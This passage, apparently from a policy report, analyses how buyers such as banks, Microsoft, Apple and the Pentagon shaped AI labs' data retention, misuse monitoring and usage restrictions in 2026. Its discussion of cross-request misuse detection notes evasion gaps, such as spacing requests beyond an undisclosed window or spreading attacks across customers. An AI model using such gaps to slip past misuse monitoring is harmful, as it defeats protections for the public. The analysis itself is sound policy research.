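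These reasons explain why a lab needs some history, but not how much. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic does not argue for 30 days in particular. A longer window would catch more attackers who space out their requests, but would also require storing more confidential material. Anthropic's announcement of the later change gives no count of attacks caught through stored data, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection a customer loses without retention.

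### How buyers reacted

Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable within two days of the launch but kept offering the model to its cloud customers. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that the company's lawyers were reviewing the retention rule and that the restriction was not an outright ban. The concern was that employees might enter confidential information about Microsoft or its customers.

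Microsoft's roles as both reseller and user explain the apparent contradiction. It earned fees from reselling Fable and left each customer to decide whether to accept the rule, but using Fable internally would have put Microsoft's own secrets at risk.

The restriction is weak evidence of deliberate pressure on Anthropic. Microsoft also bars its employees from using DeepSeek, partly over data security, so it may have been applying its normal policy. Microsoft had already begun cancelling its developers' Claude Code licences and moving those developers to its own Copilot tools. Neither TechRadar nor TechRepublic reports that Microsoft asked Anthropic to change the rule or threatened to stop selling Claude.

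The retention rule was a harder problem for regulated firms. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned them about it and repeated the warning on 1 July, when Fable returned after the government-ordered suspension. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, writes that such firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy rules, including Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This claim is probably too strong, since the GDPR sets conditions on storing personal data but does not ban a supplier from storing it for 30 days.

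Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes data retention by an outside company as difficult but possible. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. The law also limits who may read some material, and the bank's own staff already have the necessary training and clearance.

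*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses also declined to use Fable, and that ARC Prize would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have required exposing its private questions.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, but predicted that it would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

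### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

The following week, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would not follow. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI presents this as compatible with zero data retention because OpenAI does not keep the data, although the customer has to.

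Suppose a bank uses the system. An employee sends a request, and OpenAI's existing safeguards check it individually. The prompt and answer go into storage that the bank controls. OpenAI's software then examines them alongside related requests. If it finds a suspicious pattern, the bank gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how severe it is. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate using its own records and choose which to share if it appeals.

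In a second version, OpenAI stores the data in encrypted form and the bank controls the keys. Both versions have an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI keeps these for manual review because American law requires it to report such material.

The design still allows requests to be compared over time but does not allow human review by OpenAI. If an OpenAI analyst sees only a severe cyber alert, she cannot tell whether the bank is testing its own defences or a criminal has stolen an employee's password. She has to ask the bank or act on incomplete information. An attacker who spreads requests across several companies might also be harder to catch, because OpenAI's analysts could notice similar alerts from all of them but could not compare the prompts.

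The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim at the time of the preview. The claim is also narrower than it may sound, because software written by OpenAI still has to unlock and read the prompts, even if no employee does (*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*).

By early November, OpenAI had added the system to its developer documentation, which refers to a technical white paper. The documentation also reserves OpenAI's right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers on particular models, after notifying them in writing. OpenAI can then store those customers' data encrypted on its own servers, with no human review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep content its classifiers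 flag and let its staff read it. OpenAI can therefore still treat a suspicious customer much as Anthropic's June rule treated everyone.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, alongside Claude Fable 5.1. The company says it developed the safeguards with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The customers included eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an industry group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Help Net Security reports that these eight spent months working out who should hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look.

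The system lets a customer store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, manage the encryption keys, and choose fully automated review by Anthropic. If a bank chooses all three options, its prompts and answers go into, say, its existing Amazon storage. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or activity from a stolen account. It sends any alert to the bank, whose own staff investigate.

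Anthropic charges nothing for this and leaves the model's behaviour, prices and usage limits unchanged. The cloud company bills the bank for storing and moving the data.

| Arrangement | Who stores the prompts and answers | Automated checks across requests | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
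| Zero data retention with single-request checks | Neither the lab nor the cloud company | No | Only the customer, if it keeps its own copy |
| Private Safety Processing, with customer storage | The customer | Yes | The customer, which can share it with OpenAI |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options | The customer | Yes | The customer |

Sending alerts to the customer should work well when an outsider steals an account or an employee misuses one. A bank's security team, for example, can find out whether an employee had permission to look for software flaws, which an Anthropic reviewer may be unable to do. Sending alerts to the customer works badly if its managers are responsible for the misuse, because the alerts go to them. A small company might also lack the staff to read its alerts. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, which probably reduces both risks.

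Anthropic's description omits two details that matter for detection. One is the length of the rolling window, which would tell an attacker how far apart to space requests. The other is whether the software can connect alerts from different customers. If it cannot, a single attack using stolen accounts at five banks might look like five minor incidents.

The system also gives customers slightly less privacy than zero data retention, although Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* calls the two equivalent. The customer's cloud account now holds a copy of each conversation, which a hacker might steal or a court might demand. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data.

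### The rollout and the lost sales

The retention requirement remained in effect after the September announcement, although Willing describes that announcement as its end. In late November, Anthropic still kept data from Fable and Mythos for at least 30 days by default, and still said that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would roll out in phases from the autumn.

Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention. It introduced this exception as a temporary measure in September and extended it to a newer model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. The exception covers customers' own internal applications and certain products built on Claude. It does not cover Mythos, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Anthropic's classifiers still check each request, and its usage policy still applies.

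So far, the temporary exception has probably weakened detection more than the permanent design would. For about twelve weeks, some of Anthropic's largest customers have been able to use its most capable general model without the stored history that the company called essential in August. Anthropic may trust these customers not to attack anyone, but someone who stole a large bank's password could also use the model without that history.

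According to thezvi, the prospectus also discusses the problems data retention caused for Fable. He lists them among several likely reasons Anthropic's revenue grew "only" 45% in the third quarter, along with the poor reception of some Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He gives no figure for the sales lost because of the rule.

Anthropic's revenue was about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, so each percentage point of growth was worth roughly $116 million. If the data retention rule slowed growth by two points, it cost the company about $230 million in three months. The true effect could be much smaller, because a bank that refused Fable could keep paying for an older Claude model.

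### Who caused the change

Anthropic presents the new system as a response to customer feedback, and Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, says it "gives us exactly what we asked for". TechFeed, summarising a CNBC report, writes that Anthropic spent hundreds of hours discussing the alternative with customers. The rule's problems and the months of work with the banks support this account, although Anthropic has commercial reasons to say that it listens to customers.

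OpenAI's offer came too late to explain the design of Anthropic's planned rule change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic planned to change the rule but still require 30 days of retention. Bloomberg published the report on 20 August, one day after OpenAI's preview. By then, the banks had probably been working with Anthropic for some time.

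The rival offer may have had more influence on the temporary exception. The exception needed little new technology. Without it, regulated customers would have had to wait until at least the autumn, while OpenAI offered zero data retention immediately. Anthropic had identified this danger in its risk report. Its internal records could settle the question by showing whether it decided on the exception before or after 19 August.

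OpenAI was also responding to buyers. It says it previewed its system early because customers had told it "loud and clear" that they needed predictability about their data. Some of these customers were probably the same companies complaining to Anthropic. If so, buyers' demands influenced both labs, and competition between the labs made them harder to ignore.

Whether the buyers weakened the safeguard depends on what the new system is compared with. A bank that used Fable under the June rule loses Anthropic's human reviewers when it moves to the new system. But many regulated firms refused Fable under that rule and could use older models with zero data retention, where no one looked for patterns across requests. If the new system brings those firms under automated monitoring, it could catch attacks that the June rule would have missed. However, Anthropic has not widely released the system,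 and neither lab had published an independent audit of its design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared.

### Why this demand succeeded

The demand passes both parts of the earlier test, since the buyers' refusal was credible and the lab would have lost more by refusing their condition than by accepting it. The refusal was credible because regulated firms had hardly begun using Fable, so they had little to rebuild and gave up only its improvement over older models. From August, they could also point to a rival lab that offered the terms they wanted.

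It mattered to Anthropic that so many buyers had the same problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose building the new system costs $50 million a year, and a bank would spend an extra $20 million a year if it could use Fable on acceptable terms. With the 50% margin and 80% replacement rate used earlier, refusing the bank costs Anthropic only $2 million a year. Refusing a hundred such banks costs $200 million, which makes the system worth building. The replacement rate would probably also fall, as in the earlier case of banks that share a regulator.

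Each of these buyers stayed away from Fable to protect its own data, so refusing made sense whether or not others joined in. They therefore did not have to overcome the free-riding that makes joint threats difficult, as they would have if they had jointly demanded that Anthropic delay Fable until outsiders had tested it.

The new system is an account-level condition, though many accounts can have it. A company that accepts the 30-day rule uses the same Fable model as Wells Fargo, and Anthropic still decides how to train it and when to release it. None of the customers quoted in the announcement asks for a say in either decision, though they would be unlikely to do so in an announcement about data storage.

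## Case evidence from Apple

Apple obtained stricter data terms from Google on its own, before Google's models reached any iPhone. By comparison, Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers before it changed how it stored their data. Apple's reach partly explains the difference, as IBTimes UK's *Apple Taps Google Gemini to Power Siri AI* puts the number of Apple devices at over 2 billion. Apple also needs frontier models less than a cloud company or coding tool maker does, since most people buy iPhones for other reasons.

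### The ChatGPT deal

In June 2024, Apple announced that Siri, its voice assistant, would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT. Apple paid OpenAI nothing. The Star's *Apple to ‘pay’ OpenAI for ChatGPT through distribution, not cash* (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that Apple thought exposure on hundreds of millions of devices was worth at least as much as money.

OpenAI expected to earn billions of dollars a year from people who tried ChatGPT in Siri and then bought a subscription, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026). Apple takes a cut of subscriptions bought through the iPhone's settings.

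Details of Apple's contract with OpenAI emerged from a lawsuit that xAI filed against both companies in August 2025. xAI claimed that the deal was exclusive and held back xAI's chatbot, Grok. OpenAI responded in a September 2026 court filing that it had asked for two years of mutual exclusivity and Apple had refused. SMARTmania's *Propadák jako alibi?* reports that Apple insisted on a clause allowing it to add competing services or build its own. Koenig's (2026) *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix iPhone Placement Antitrust Case* reports that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, wants a jury to decide whether the deal was non-exclusive. The trial should start in January 2027.

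Apple launched the feature in December 2024 but left it off by default. Users had to take several steps to turn it on and then say or type "ChatGPT" to get an answer from it. Within a month, OpenAI had lowered its forecast of how many users the deal would bring. By the time xAI sued, the feature was "dramatically underperforming", according to OpenAI's filing, quoted in TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’*.

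OpenAI has a reason to play down the feature's popularity, because a feature that few people used can hardly have harmed xAI. The public version of the filing also blacks out the key figures. But OpenAI cut its forecast seven months before the lawsuit, so it probably did not invent its disappointment for the court. In *How Good Is The Apple Deal for OpenAI?*, Palazzolo had also concluded by early 2025 that the partnership probably hadn't helped OpenAI financially.

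Apple's success in this negotiation left it with little leverage afterwards. OpenAI received no payment from Apple and few new subscribers, and it had to pay for the computing power to answer Siri users' questions, so its margin on Apple (*m* in the earlier formula) may have been negative. If Apple had threatened in 2026 to remove ChatGPT unless OpenAI tested its models more carefully, OpenAI could have refused and lost almost nothing. The threat would have been much more likely to work in early 2024, when OpenAI still expected the deal to bring in billions.

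OpenAI had little leverage over Apple either. It tried to renegotiate, but the talks stalled, and by May 2026 it was considering legal action. An OpenAI executive complained to Bloomberg that Apple hadn't "even made an honest effort". Apple could leave the feature hard to find because its phones sold well without it.

### The contest to power the new Siri

Apple was in a weaker position when it needed a model for Siri itself. In 2024, it had promised a much more capable Siri, but it had to postpone the release from 2025 to 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Why OpenAI is considering legal action against Apple over Siri AI deal*. In June 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple was considering models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year. By August, Apple was also talking to Google.

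Apple chose Google's Gemini as the basis for the next Apple Foundation Models, which run Siri and Apple's other AI features. The companies announced the multi-year agreement on 12 January in a joint statement published by Google (2026), but did not disclose the price. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites its earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

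If both reported prices are right, Google accepted a fraction of what Anthropic wanted. Competition among the labs probably helped Apple. But price may not have been the deciding factor, since Apple said in the statement that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for its models.

The agreement has also made Apple more dependent on one lab than it was under the ChatGPT deal. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que ChatGPT tenía un bajo rendimiento en Siri* (2026) reports that Apple developed its new models by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a more powerful one, in this case Gemini. To change labs, Apple would have to repeat much of that work and test Siri again. Removing ChatGPT would take far less effort.

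### Letting users choose

Apple has also considered letting users choose among labs. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) describes a planned feature called Extensions, which would let people use any participating chatbot in Siri and Apple's writing and image tools. Pritchard (2026) points out in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* that the feature was missing from Apple's June announcements. The new Siri app did let users switch to ChatGPT.

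In September, AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported that test versions of Apple's software contained code for replacing Siri's AI with alternatives. But later that month, Infobae reported that Apple had still not launched an extension for any other chatbot.

Extensions would nearly eliminate switching costs for users but could reduce Apple's leverage as a buyer. Apple currently chooses the model behind Siri, but with Extensions it would mostly provide access to the models users choose.

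Apple might also have less reason to demand safeguards. It plans to say that it is not responsible for what other companies' models produce, according to ETV Bharat's *Apple To Let Users Choose Third-Party AI Models To Power Siri* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) adds that Apple could earn more from AI subscriptions sold through its App Store. If it does, a lab that delays a popular model would also delay some of Apple's income.

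### The terms Apple obtained

The known terms concern money, privacy, branding and Apple's freedom to use other labs.

| Type of term | ChatGPT in Siri | Gemini as the base for Apple's models |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Apple pays nothing and takes a cut of some subscriptions | Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year |
| Freedom to use other labs | The contract explicitly allows it | Not disclosed |
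| Privacy: where the model runs | OpenAI's servers | Apple's devices and its Private Cloud Compute servers |
| Privacy: what the lab sees | OpenAI answers the question, but can train on it only if the user links a ChatGPT account | Google gets no Apple user data |
| Branding | Users see the ChatGPT name | Apple uses its own names for the assistant and the models |
| Safety | None reported | None reported |

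The rule on linked accounts comes from an earlier OpenAI filing, described in *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*. AppleInsider reports that Google confirmed it will not receive Apple users' data. That promise may become harder to check if Siri outgrows Apple's own servers. *With iOS 27, Apple may open Siri to Gemini, Claude, more* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that Apple has asked Google to look into setting up dedicated servers for Siri.

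The privacy terms have the same drawback as zero data retention, and leave Apple to look for misuse of Siri. The danger is probably smaller than with Claude Fable, because a phone assistant is a poor tool for breaking into a company's network.

No lab-wide condition appears in any of these reports, though Apple may have asked for one privately, since both contracts are largely secret. Apple says it considers safety when choosing partners, and argued in its defence against xAI that the law does not require it to work with every chatbot "regardless of quality, privacy or safety considerations". But its known complaints about OpenAI are about other matters. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Weighs Legal Action Against Apple* mentions data privacy and the hiring of Apple's engineers, and in July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that it stole trade secrets to build hardware.

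Apple may have little need to ask Google for safeguards. The Indian Express expects Google to supply a model that can produce language but has not had the later training that shapes its behaviour. Apple could then train its own version to refuse dangerous requests. This would protect people from harm done with Siri, but it would not change the Gemini that Google sells to everyone else.

### What a lab would lose if Apple left

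Apple's reported payment of $1 billion is tiny for Google. It is about 0.25% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $400 billion in 2025. It would be about 2% of revenue for a lab the size of OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026.

However, losing $1 billion from Apple could reduce a lab's profit more than losing the same amount from an ordinary customer. With the 50% margin and 80% replacement rate used earlier, a lab loses only $100 million a year when a $1 billion customer leaves. But Apple runs the model largely on its own hardware, so Google has few serving costs and would free little computing power to sell to others if Apple left. Google might lose nearly the whole $1 billion, which is still only half the $2 billion cost of the lab-wide condition in the earlier example.

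A deal with Apple can also bring a lab prestige. Alphabet's market value briefly passed $4 trillion after its deal was announced. If the deal accounted for even 0.1% of that value, it added $4 billion, or four years of Apple's payments. Investors might react just as strongly if Apple left, especially over a safety problem.

The value of reaching Apple's customers is less certain because it depends on how prominently Apple displays the lab's product, as OpenAI discovered. Google gets neither its own brand on Siri nor Apple users' data, so it probably gains less from this exposure than one would expect from the number of iPhones.

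Google has much more at stake with Apple in search, where it pays billions of dollars a year for its place in the Safari browser. Apple could threaten to favour another search engine unless Google made Gemini safer, but it would risk losing those billions, probably for a safeguard that mostly protected people outside its own business.

### The App Store and Grok

Apple has another kind of power over labs because it decides which apps iPhone users can get from its App Store. It used this power against xAI in January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. OECD's *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal* (2026) puts the number of sexualised images in the millions, citing the campaign group CCDH. Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove Grok and X, Elon Musk's social network, from their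 app stores, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office.

Apple kept both apps in the App Store but privately pressured their developers. This became public in April, when NBC News obtained a letter Apple had sent to the senators. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that both apps broke its guidelines and demanded a plan to improve moderation. It rejected xAI's first update to Grok as inadequate. Apple then accepted the changes to X but warned that it would remove Grok unless xAI did more. It approved Grok after a further submission.

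xAI limited image editing to paying users, restricted the editing of pictures of real people and blocked some requests in certain countries, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. These changes did not fully solve the problem. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) notes that users could easily get around some of them.

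Apple probably caused at least part of the improvement, because xAI had to submit further changes after Apple rejected its first attempt. It is harder to say how much, because xAI was also under political pressure and the country-specific blocks look more like a response to national laws than to Apple's guidelines.

The limits on image editing in Grok are closer to a lab-wide condition than anything Apple is known to have obtained as a buyer, because they seem to have applied to Grok's users generally, including those without iPhones. By contrast, when Microsoft held back Grok 4 on Azure, it could be sure of affecting only its own customers. But xAI changed what people could do with Grok, and there is no report that Apple asked xAI to train or test its next model differently.

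Apple's threat also differs from a buyer's because Apple was not paying for Grok. xAI risked losing access to iPhone users, many of whom could not easily install the app any other way. They could still use Grok in a web browser, but some would not bother, and xAI could not replace those users by finding others with iPhones.

The same power could matter more to a lab that relies on consumer subscriptions, as OpenAI did in 2024. If Apple's removal of the ChatGPT app cost OpenAI 5% of its $50 billion in annualised revenue, then at a 50% margin OpenAI would lose $1.25 billion a year in profit, more than the reported payment for Gemini. The 5% is only a guess, but it shows why a lab might worry more about Apple's app review than about its purchasing decisions.

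Apple would struggle to use the App Store to impose conditions on how labs develop models. Its reviewers can test whether an app produces illegal images, but they cannot tell from the app whether a lab has secured a model still in training. Like Google, Apple would also look self-interested if it demanded that a rival delay a model. xAI has already sued Apple for allegedly favouring ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store. Apple settled in September 2026 on terms that remain secret, and Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court would not let even OpenAI see them.

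## Case evidence from the Pentagon and other US agencies

Apple pressed xAI to restrict what Grok could do, whereas the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, pressed Anthropic in 2026 to remove restrictions on Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to stop many of Anthropic's other customers from buying Claude.

### The demand and the deadline

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal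 autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits at the time. In July 2025, it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an all-lawful-uses clause. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

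Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a national security label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

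Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then issued an order to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

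Negotiations continued even so. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei to say, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### What the other labs signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. The terms it published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and keep its security-cleared staff involved.

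OpenAI said these terms protected much the same limits that Anthropic wanted. But if the Pentagon rewrites its policy on human control of weapons, a limit that depends on that policy may change too, whereas Anthropic's ban would have stayed until Anthropic agreed to lift it. In an internal memo leaked to The Information and described in Judge Lin's order, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He had reason to criticise a rival that had just taken his company's place, and OpenAI had equally good reason to present its terms as strict.

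xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems a few days earlier. Google followed in the spring. The Information reported that Google's contract allows any lawful government purpose. It adds that the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. In May, the Pentagon named Microsoft among several companies that had agreed to supply AI for lawful operational use on classified networks. The full contracts are not public, so some of these companies may have obtained technical safeguards that the reports leave out. Still, Hegseth's January order makes it unlikely that any of them kept a ban on a lawful use.

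### The contract and the ban

The $200 million agreement gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year over two years, or 0.7% of Anthropic's run rate of about $14 billion in February 2026. With the 50% margin and 80% replacement rate used earlier, losing it would cost Anthropic about $10 million a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, so it took in $100 million about every 13 hours.

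The ban on contractors threatened much more revenue than the loss of the Pentagon's own contract. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A $3 billion loss, for example, would be 30 times the contract's yearly value and, with the same margin and replacement rate, would reduce Anthropic's profit by $300 million a year.

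Anthropic had an interest in giving the court a large estimate, but some customers did react. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to weapons.

Anthropic's revenue then rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third. This growth does not show what the full ban would have cost, because Lin suspended most of it on 26 March, after less than a month. A narrower exclusion from defense work stayed in force but did not stop the company from growing. But Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and it could have grown faster without the exclusion.

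Anthropic valued the two restrictions more than the contract, and apparently enough to risk the ban. Lin found that they were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so dropping them would mainly have meant giving up a principle. Anthropic told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have expected the courts to block the ban, which would have made refusing less risky than it appears from the $300 million.

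### What the courts allowed

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

Lin ruled on the first designation on 27 August. She found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition, because openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had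 repeatedly offered to help with the move.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second designation. On 8 April it had refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than the military's control over its AI supply in wartime.

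On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they took "manipulate" to include training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even with good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for hostile or deceptive acts. She said the ruling left contractors a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

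| Government measure | Who had to stop using or buying Claude | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's own purchases | The Pentagon | Lawful under both rulings |
| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers of national security systems | Struck down |
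| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Ruled unlawful |
| Hegseth's announcement | Military contractors, in all their business | Ruled unlawful; the government conceded it had no authority |

The rulings therefore let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain but do not let it make every military contractor boycott Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers had already conceded that the first designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other work, or as an ordinary tool for writing military software.

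National Law Review notes that the surviving ban applies to work done "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, which leaves unclear whether a contractor can use Claude in its accounting or personnel software. A company with shared systems might find it easier to remove Claude entirely than to prove that no one used it on a defense contract. The Pentagon could then influence far more of Anthropic's sales than it has formally restricted.

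The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for arguing in public, in which case a lab that refused quietly might only have lost its contract. Katsas thought the reason was Anthropic's refusal, and on that view any lab that refuses an essential term could face the same exclusion. Trump's and Hegseth's posts support Lin's view, since both attacked the company's politics and rhetoric. But Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei's public refusal, and the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of its advocacy on AI safety, as the D.C. Circuit noted.

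Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

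### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon had made itself unusually dependent on one lab. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. Michael later admitted that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model could have fallen behind its rivals.

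Much of the difficulty came from Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. Analysts use it to review satellite images and drone footage. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays a BBC report, says that Claude and other language models helped them identify possible targets and prepare one-page summaries for commanders. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth announced the phase-out, so replacing Claude meant changing a system that people were using in a war.

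In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The six-month deadline passed at the end of August. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

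On 5 October, the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The statement came 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, more than five weeks past the deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had used Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran as recently as the previous week. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* also quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, who says the delay shows that these models are "not just plug and play".

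Even that statement may have been too broad. On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he replied "Not for sort of war activities" and also ruled out supply chain work and anything Anthropic had refused to do. His answer leaves open other uses, perhaps of Claude Mythos, which he had earlier called a "separate national security moment" because it is good at finding software vulnerabilities. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos in the spring.

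The months of delay overstate the technical work of switching in some ways, because the Pentagon had permission to keep using Claude for half a year, was fighting a war, and could have hoped for a settlement or waited for the courts. But it could also give orders to its staff, and several large companies were competing to help. A bank with a similarly embedded model might need as long, though it would not have to bring a new lab onto classified networks. Anthropic's security clearance for such work had taken 18 months.

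Accounts of how users felt about the change also conflict. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. A former senior official told the BBC that there was concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools, and another source said employees had used Claude throughout the dispute. None of them offers a test comparing the models on the same military tasks.

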